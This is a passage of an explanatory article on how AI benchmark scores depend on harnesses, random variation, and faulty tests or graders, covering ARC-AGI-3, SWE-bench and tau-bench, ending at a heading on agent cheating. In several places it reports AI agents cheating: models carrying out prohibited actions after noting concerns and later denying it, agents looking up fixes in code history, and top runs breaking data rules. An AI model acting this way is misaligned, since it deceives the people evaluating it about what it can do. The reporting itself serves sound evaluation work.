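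OpenAI wrote a new version of the harness with two features from its own API switched on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier private reasoning available on later turns, and compaction summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. With both, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. It also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

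This is good evidence that the original harness lowered the model's score. The model and the games stayed the same, and the settings are available to any developer who wants to repeat the test. But OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it gave no separate scores for the two settings, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the scores are not directly comparable because Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private games in the foundation's harness. The choice of games mattered too, since Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the original harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the foundation had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning effort.

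### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation ran it both ways on the semi-private games. Its "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its "Provider Adapter" harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score and cost for every effort level:

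| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

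With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness. Using the adapter was also cheaper at every reasoning effort level. On the cases that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

In the standard harness, reasoning effort made a large difference to scores, but more effort didn't always help. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. With reasoning switched off, the model may do more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does that working in hidden reasoning, which the harness doesn't keep. The high cost of the run with no reasoning fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. ARC Prize reports only one run at each setting, so some of the difference could also be chance.

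In the standard harness, Astra had to write notes to remember anything. It invented a shorthand for them, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player faces. Notes like these preserve the state of the game well, but the model has to predict what it will need later.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it could solve.

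### How the 99.9% was reported

OpenAI's launch table listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness with two settings changed, but didn't mention there that the other two scores came from the standard harness.

The comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% spread widely. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. Some reporters were more careful. On 3 September, Buntz (2026) put the lower figure first in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

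In the standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement for a model released two months later. The other harness has no equivalent pair of scores, because Sol's only score with retained reasoning and compaction is the 38.3% that OpenAI measured on the public games. The foundation's documents are also inconsistent about which games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

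Even so, the headline in The Next Web is overstated. Sol had the same two features and scored far below 99.9%, so Astra's result came from a better model as well as a better harness.

OpenAI's launch figures also kept changing. The 98.6% in its draft for journalists is exactly what ARC Prize measured for Astra at maximum effort, but the published figure is much closer to the result of the high-effort run. OpenAI probably just switched to the better of two real results, which fits its stated practice of reporting the highest score at any effort level.

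Other changes are harder to explain. According to The Next Web's summary of Fortune's comparison of archived copies, Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI also doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on a hacking test, then said it was considering reversing the change because the higher score used an effort level that customers can't buy. It temporarily took the whole post down and said it could not disclose why.

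Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called this "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought it was routine, since developers are often still adjusting the model, harness and grading hours before a launch. Chen suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. This would help in either case, because outsiders currently can't tell whether a company corrected a mistake or reran the test to get a better score.

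### One interface for all, or the settings users get

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a system handles a problem that nobody prepared it for, and a harness can distort that measurement by including people's knowledge of the problem. To demonstrate this, the foundation built as much human knowledge as it could into a harness and scored 95.3% on the public games, a result listed on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

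Results from less extreme harnesses can also be misleading. The foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses while seeing only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all of the public games. With one of them, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. A harness can therefore help greatly on one new game and not at all on another, so results obtained with it are a poor basis for a general claim about the model. The foundation concluded that gains on familiar games don't carry over to new ones, but the example doesn't quite support this, since neither game was among the three the researchers had seen.

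A single minimal interface avoids much of this by giving every model the same prompt and information, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. The foundation also considers deciding what to write down part of the ability being tested, and believes a truly general AI should be able to do this.

But a minimal interface doesn't suit every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages that remain available throughout a task, and the standard harness removes them. A human tester can remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the standard harness seems to fall short of the foundation's own policy of giving people and AI systems the same test as far as possible. The prompt contains no warning that everything outside the model's reply will disappear. It does include the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so the foundation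 could answer that a capable system should put its plans there.

OpenAI argues that people should test models with the settings their users get. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, both use retained reasoning and compaction. A company deciding whether to buy Astra for long tasks has little reason to care how the model performs without them. These settings also contain no knowledge of puzzle games, so the objection to the Duke harness doesn't apply.

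The weakness of this approach is that each developer can choose its own conditions. A comparison between two models then also compares their developers' systems for managing memory, and each developer has an incentive to keep looking for settings that raise its score. Customers who run the model through other software may not get the same features.

François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. In a response quoted by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every API user. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue", but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

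The standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same basic setup and must manage their own notes, while the adapter shows what a customer can get from the model with its developer's tools. Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, and neither is the "real" score because they measure different things. ARC Prize has said it will report both from now on.

### Why some harness swaps matter and others don't

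Other benchmarks have shown swings this large. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs models through shared harnesses on nine benchmarks. On a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, it compared SWE-Agent, a harness made for software work, with its own general-purpose harness. Zhang and colleagues report that switching from SWE-Agent to the general-purpose harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. The largest swing was nearly 48 points, for OpenAI's o4-mini.

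Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. To test this, they ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness didn't compress the history or retry failed tool calls. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

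| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by only 2.5 to 5. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much of the variance in scores as the model did. A different model came first under each harness.

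The harnesses mattered more than the models partly because the team picked models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and harnesses that were meant to differ. Some of the changes in ranking are also fragile. Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 in the middle column by half a point, or one attempt out of 200.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, October 2026) reported much smaller differences. Liu and Han compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, three harnesses that programmers use. Claude Code and OpenCode have long instructions, special tools for editing files and automatic compaction, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line. They also reran models in the same harness to see how much scores varied when nothing was changed.

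DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 87.0% and 88.8% in all six runs on the 400 tasks of SpreadsheetBench Verified. The margins of error ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. No other model was tested on this benchmark, but the results on SWE-bench Verified were similar for most of the seven models tested there. On that benchmark's 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness, while swapping the model changed 26%.

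There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks. The likely cause was a limit on reply length. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended at that point. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

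HAL found swings of 34 points or more, while Liu and Han mostly found differences too small to measure. Chance can't explain that contrast, but the quality of the harnesses probably explains a good deal of it. Fixing a broken harness can change a score greatly, while swapping one good harness for another often changes it very little. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are all competent at connecting a model to a code repository. A general-purpose harness may not be, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left basic features out of their minimal one. Liu and Han describe another study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a bare-bones connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

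Results also depend on whether the harness matches the model's training. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on recordings from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. OpenAI's gpt-oss model, which kept calling a tool that its harness didn't have, is a similar case. So is GPT-5.6 Sol without its retained reasoning.

The type of task may matter just as much. A coding agent's progress is mostly stored in files, so if the harness drops part of the history, the model can reopen the files or rerun the tests. In ARC-AGI-3, the most important thing to keep is the model's theory of how the game works, which exists only in its reasoning and notes, so losing it sets the model back much further.

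The scoring widens the gap further. SWE-bench counts only whether the model fixed the problem, so wasted steps raise the bill and leave the score alone. Liu and Han did find large differences in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With another model, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 steps per task where Claude Code needed 104. If SWE-bench squared efficiency as ARC-AGI-3 does, that difference alone would cut a score to about 54% of its value:

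(104 ÷ 141)² ≈ 0.54

The age of the models is a weaker explanation. The HAL models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better to unfamiliar tools. The score of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in Liu and Han's study, differed by only about 2 points between harnesses on the larger task set. But Astra is also a recent model, and it gained 37 points from the adapter. Nobody appears to have run the 2025 models in the newer harnesses, which would separate the effects of model age and harness quality.

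The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule about whether the harness or the model matters more. In Liu and Han's summary of another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Testing a wide range of models makes the choice of model look important, and including a very poor harness does the same for the choice of harness.

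### The case for disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a "Harness Card" with every score on a long task. The card would describe the tools, the step limits, how the harness manages the history, when it retries, how it checks the model's work, what it records and when it asks a person for approval. The proposal wouldn't require everyone to use the same harness.

Two lines on a card would have been enough to alert readers that the ARC-AGI-3 harness discards private reasoning after each action and drops the oldest history after 175,000 characters. Anthropic's "minimal" *FireRed* harness may have kept all of Fable 5's reasoning or very little of it, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much that can matter.

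A card would show readers what differed between two scores, but not how much each difference contributed. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, with everything else held constant. Liu and Han would also run each combination a second time. The minimum of eight runs would cost about $139,000 on ARC-AGI-3, even at the price of Astra's cheapest run. Few outsiders could pay this, so most will still depend on clear labels.

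ARC Prize promised such labels in September, but they are easy to omit from a summary table. In November 2026, its *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same column included Astra's score from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's and Claude Opus 5's scores from the standard harness, without labelling which was which.

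## How much results vary from run to run

A single run, like each of Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, can't show how much of a score is due to chance. Measuring that requires running the same model in the same harness many times with nothing changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did this with three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points.

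### Why identical runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs therefore soon use different words. With one model, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by about the fifth token. A different word can lead to a different first command, and from there to a different solution.

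Testers can turn this randomness off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. In the experiment, this delayed the split but didn't make the scores steadier. Qwen3-32B's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in one harness. The setting also lowered another model's average score by 11 points.

Part of the remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference can decide which one the software picks.

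On one task, two zero-temperature runs of Qwen3-32B matched for 93 tokens, after which one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and solved the task. The test environment also adds some variation, for example through timing, which the experiment doesn't separate from variation caused by the arithmetic.

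When a slow server causes a response to exceed the time limit, the model's answer can be marked wrong. Only a few responses exceeded Epoch AI's ten-minute limit when it compared hosting companies, but an agent that needs hundreds of responses is much more likely to have at least one time out.

Epoch AI considers the hosting company the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models. Some companies rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, and others returned empty answers or cut them off early. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times before marking the question wrong, so some of the gaps in scores reflect poor service rather than a faulty copy of the model. The developer MiniMax also reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers. Rerunning a test through the same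 company and interface would not reveal a problem like this, because the problem would affect every run.

### The error of a score

Even with perfect service, a benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that someone could have set. If a model solves 60% of 500 tasks,

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 4.3 points, so it runs from 55.7% to 64.3%.

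That interval covers two kinds of luck: which tasks were in the test, and how the model happened to do on them in that run. Rerunning the same tasks averages out only the second kind. In the SWE-bench experiment, the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. Variances add, so the part that comes from the choice of tasks is about

√(2.2² − 1.5²) ≈ 1.6 points.

Five runs would narrow the interval from ±4.3 to ±3.4 points, and no number of reruns could get it below ±3.1. A single run on 1,000 tasks would narrow it to ±3.0, with the same number of task attempts as two runs on 500.

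Scores vary more from run to run on tests with few questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports results from running each model three times on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point, but on a test with only 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose a second model scores 64% on the same 500 tasks. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points, and a 4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

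But the models attempted the same tasks, and a task that both solved or both failed doesn't favour either of them. Say the new model solved 40 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 20 that the old one solved. The standard error of the difference is then

√(40 + 20 − 20² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points.

The lead is now about 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. An outsider needs the result for each task to do this calculation, but launch tables give only the totals.

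Even with pairing, a very small test will often miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that with 445 tasks they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. With 45 tasks, they would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 100 coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant even with five runs per model.

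### What one finished game supports

A claim that a model finished a game rests on one task and often on one run. A model with a 5% success rate would still finish on one attempt in twenty, so one success in one attempt supports only a success rate above 5%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

Even this assumes that the claimant made one attempt. If a system succeeds one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

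1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. A reader who knows only that at least one of ten attempts succeeded can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is above about 0.5%. If the model had made only one attempt and succeeded, that bound would be 5%.

Unreported attempts distort a benchmark score much less than a claim to have won a game. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, the best of ten complete runs would be about 2.3 points above the average. But a system that usually fails at a game can win once in ten attempts, and its developer can report only the win.

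Fable 5 may have finished *FireRed* on its first try, and 5% is a lower bound rather than a best guess. A model also couldn't finish a long game by luck alone, since that takes thousands of sensible moves. But none of this shows whether the next run would also finish or get stuck in a cave, and neither do Hu's single runs.

Other tests suggest that individual outcomes can vary between runs even when the average is stable. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 with the same setup. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. The team chose GLM-5.1 because they expected its results to vary. On *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, 49 of 280 pass-or-fail outcomes changed at least once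 in five runs. A finished game is likewise a single outcome, with no averaging to reduce the variation.

### Any attempt, the average or every attempt

When a tester does make several attempts, the result can mean success in any of them (pass@k), the average, or success in all of them (pass^k). Bjarnason and colleagues give all three for DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, with five attempts per task:

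| What counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Success in at least one of five attempts | 52.9% |
| Average over attempts | 34.4% |
| Success in all five attempts | 15.5% |

The highest of the three scores is more than three times the lowest, and the other two can't be worked out from the average. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success, the model would solve about 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% every time. The real figures are much closer together because the model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Anyone reporting such a result therefore has to publish the result of each attempt, or at least all three scores.

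Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is fair when the user can tell which attempt worked, for instance by running a program's tests, but misleading when the user has to use the first answer. Reports that give a single headline number rarely explain this distinction.

Reporting only the best run can also mean reporting a result obtained by cheating. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, including the seven with the highest scores.

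### Rankings that change when nothing else does

The flight-delay experiment ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times on a single task. It scored each resulting program by its chance of ranking a late flight above an on-time one. The pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation among runs of the same pairing was 0.0107.

Results varied so much that comparisons based on only a few runs were not much better than guessing. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings that used the same model, with three rule-abiding runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. A larger model clearly beat a smaller one on average, but comparing one run of each would still have put the smaller model ahead 28% of the time.

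Rankings are more stable when the systems' scores are further apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents through three rounds. The same agents came first, second and last each time, but those in third and fourth swapped places, and those in fifth to seventh changed order. The winner's score ranged from 32.7% to 40.2%.

Ratings can exaggerate such swings because solving a few more problems can raise a rating by many points. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), the model MiniMax-M2 received ratings of 1832, 1503 and 1483 on the same programming contests, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948. With only one run of each, the gap between the two models could have been about 90 points or more than 400.

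### Google DeepMind's test of easy questions

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures whether models get easy questions right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, which come in 136 groups of four close variants. The team asked 18 models each question six times, without letting them use tools.

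The main score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right on all four attempts at each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

| Model | Single answer | At least one of four attempts | All four attempts | All 16 answers in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
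| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Astra's first three scores are almost identical, so its mistakes were mostly on the same questions every time. Its score falls to 92.4% mainly because one failed variant is enough to fail a group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent. Its rate of succeeding at least once was 31 points higher than its rate of succeeding every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

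These figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one earlier model had got it wrong. Human raters, with one attempt each, answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the team had removed those that fewer than three of four raters solved. The results therefore don't show that people are more reliable than the best models.

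### How many runs to report, and what they cost

A benchmark claim should include the number of tasks, the number of complete runs, the average score and a 95% interval that accounts for the choice of tasks. For a test with 500 tasks, five runs is a sensible target, since further runs barely narrow the interval. Short question-and-answer tests are cheaper to repeat, and Epoch AI says testers usually run them 8 to 32 times.

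Telling two close models apart takes more. To detect a real gap four times in five, a tester needs roughly

runs of each model ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)².

If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap between two models takes nine runs of each, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. Even with that many runs, the result applies only to the tasks in the test. For the flight-delay agents, the same formula gives 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

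Anyone claiming a single feat should decide on the number of attempts beforehand and list every attempt, including abandoned ones. Five successes in five attempts would support a success rate above 55%, and 29 in 29 would support one above 90%.

The cost of repeated runs depends almost entirely on the length of the task. One flight-delay run cost $0.08 with the agent pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, so 113 runs would cost about $9 and $210 respectively. The two estimates from Hu's figures put the cost of a *FireRed* playthrough between $735 and $5,800. Five playthroughs would cost about $3,700 to $29,000, and 29 would cost about $21,000 to $168,000.

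A developer may reasonably decide that 29 playthroughs of a children's game are not worth the money, but it can disclose how many attempts it has already made at almost no cost.

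## What transcripts and audits of the tests reveal

Repeated runs average out luck, but they don't correct faults in the test itself. A correctly computed score can still mislead readers if the model could look up the answer, the grader was wrong, or the model had seen the task in training. Outsiders can look for these problems by reading transcripts or auditing the test. In 2026, checks like these led OpenAI to withdraw support for two of the best-known coding benchmarks within five months.

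### What a reader of transcripts looks for

If a model looked up the answer, the evidence is in its actions, such as the files it opened and the searches it made. Evaluators at the US agency NIST call this "solution contamination", which means that an agent used information the test's designers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the realistic situation. They searched old transcripts with an automated tool and found agents on SWE-bench Verified that had looked up later versions of the code they had to fix. People confirmed each case that NIST reported, but the tool may have missed others.

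A transcript reader can find a faulty grader by comparing a failed answer with the task's wording and the reason the answer failed. If good answers keep failing because they lack a name that wasn't in the task, the test is probably at fault. Graders that pass bad answers are harder to find because few people check answers that passed.

If a model saw a task in training, it may have information that the task didn't provide, as when Fable 5 planned a *FireRed* errand before it had come up in the game. OpenAI found a similar case in a coding task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests required a setting called "edit_only" that was not explicitly requested in the task description. GPT-5.2's private reasoning included the setting, a guess at which version of Django had introduced it, and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

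OpenAI could read that reasoning because GPT-5.2 is its own model. Outsiders who test a closed model usually get a summary of its reasoning or nothing, and in this case they would have seen only correct code. They can still catch a model looking up an answer, because that action appears in the transcript, but a model can remember an answer without leaving any trace. The transcript also may not show that a substitute model wrote the answer.

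Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to tell a deliberate breach from a misunderstanding. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of five models on cybersecurity tests, in which an automated monitor read both their reasoning and their actions. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. Someone who saw only the actions would have missed the concerns. Asking the models afterwards is a poor substitute for a transcript. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

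### SWE-bench Verified

In the original SWE-bench (2023), a model receives a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must write a fix. The project's own tests, which the model can't see, check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. Some of these tests rejected good fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented them as a more reliable, "human-validated" version of the benchmark.

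It became a standard test for new models, but by early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults:

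- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular implementation. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that the task never gave.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

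The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached. The true share of faulty problems in the benchmark could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably, where overly lenient tests would be most likely to go unnoticed.

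OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. To check whether models had memorised the benchmark, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about every problem, with up to 15 turns for each. GPT-5 had the correct fix, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much.

Given only the problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix exactly, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. The published example for GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence because the hint given to the model already described most of the fix.

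These examples show that some of the problems were in the training data of all three models. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model had memorized or how much this raised its score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of two older coding benchmarks that found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the questions most and least similar to their training data. Part of that gap may exist because common kinds of problem are also easier.

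On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers also stop and use SWE-bench Pro instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence also implicated its own model, and anyone can check the faulty tests it described.

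### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro comes from the company Scale AI and has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes:

1. An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
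2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often clears up an apparently vague instruction. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The reviewers found tests that were too strict or too lenient, and instructions that were misleading or left out requirements. The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could not find faults in the tasks it had missed.

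The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. By the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have guessed unstated requirements, benefited from lenient tests, or looked up or remembered the fixes.

Models could look up the fix because the public test environments still contained the project's later history. Gupta and colleagues found that this leak raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied fixes from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Such copying is fairly easy to spot in a transcript but can't be detected from the score alone.

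OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after less than five months, on 8 July 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Problem reports and tests from real projects were part of a longer conversation between programmers, so they often don't make sense as self-contained exam questions.

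### A grader that overwrote the evidence

Sometimes the tasks are sound but the grading software is faulty. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) audited the grader of tau-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers by changing a database. The grader compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced, and checks that the agent's replies contain certain required text.

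To work out what the database should contain, the grader resets the one the agent has been using, carries out the correct actions in it, and leaves it in that state. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because the grader records the agent's result first. But Chen's harness graded each conversation a second time after it had ended. By then the database contained the correct answer whatever the agent had done, so an agent that changed nothing and just said goodbye could pass the database check.

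Chen had already collected 4,320 conversations this way, using four agents on 30 tasks. Chen couldn't repeat the model runs exactly, but had a record of every tool call and replayed them on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals. The replay changed 1,244 verdicts (28.8% of the total) from pass to fail and none from fail to pass.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score |
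|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| All four | 94.3% | 65.5% |

After the correction, DeepSeek's agent fell from first place to third. Its original lead of 0.3 points was well within chance, but it now trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). The fault had therefore hidden a real difference between the agents on these tasks. The top two were still too close to rank.

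Chen could make this correction only because the harness had kept its own record of the agents' actions. A grader can corrupt transcripts too. Chen cites a report, posted on tau-bench's code repository, that in 1,523 of 2,334 airline-task transcripts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the grader's correct actions appeared after the agent's own. In 58 of them, the transcript showed a complete correct solution although the agent had called no tools. Someone reading those transcripts could easily credit the agent with the grader's work.

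Chen also wrote eight checks to find such faults before a benchmark is used. One confirms that an agent fails if it does nothing, and another confirms that grading doesn't change the database. When Chen deliberately broke the grader in various ways, the checks caught 54 of 57 cases. They did not catch a fault in the real grader, which accepts a wrong number if it contains the digits of the right one. If the answer were 15, for example, 150 would pass. The corrected scores may still be slightly too high as a result.

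### How often agents cheat

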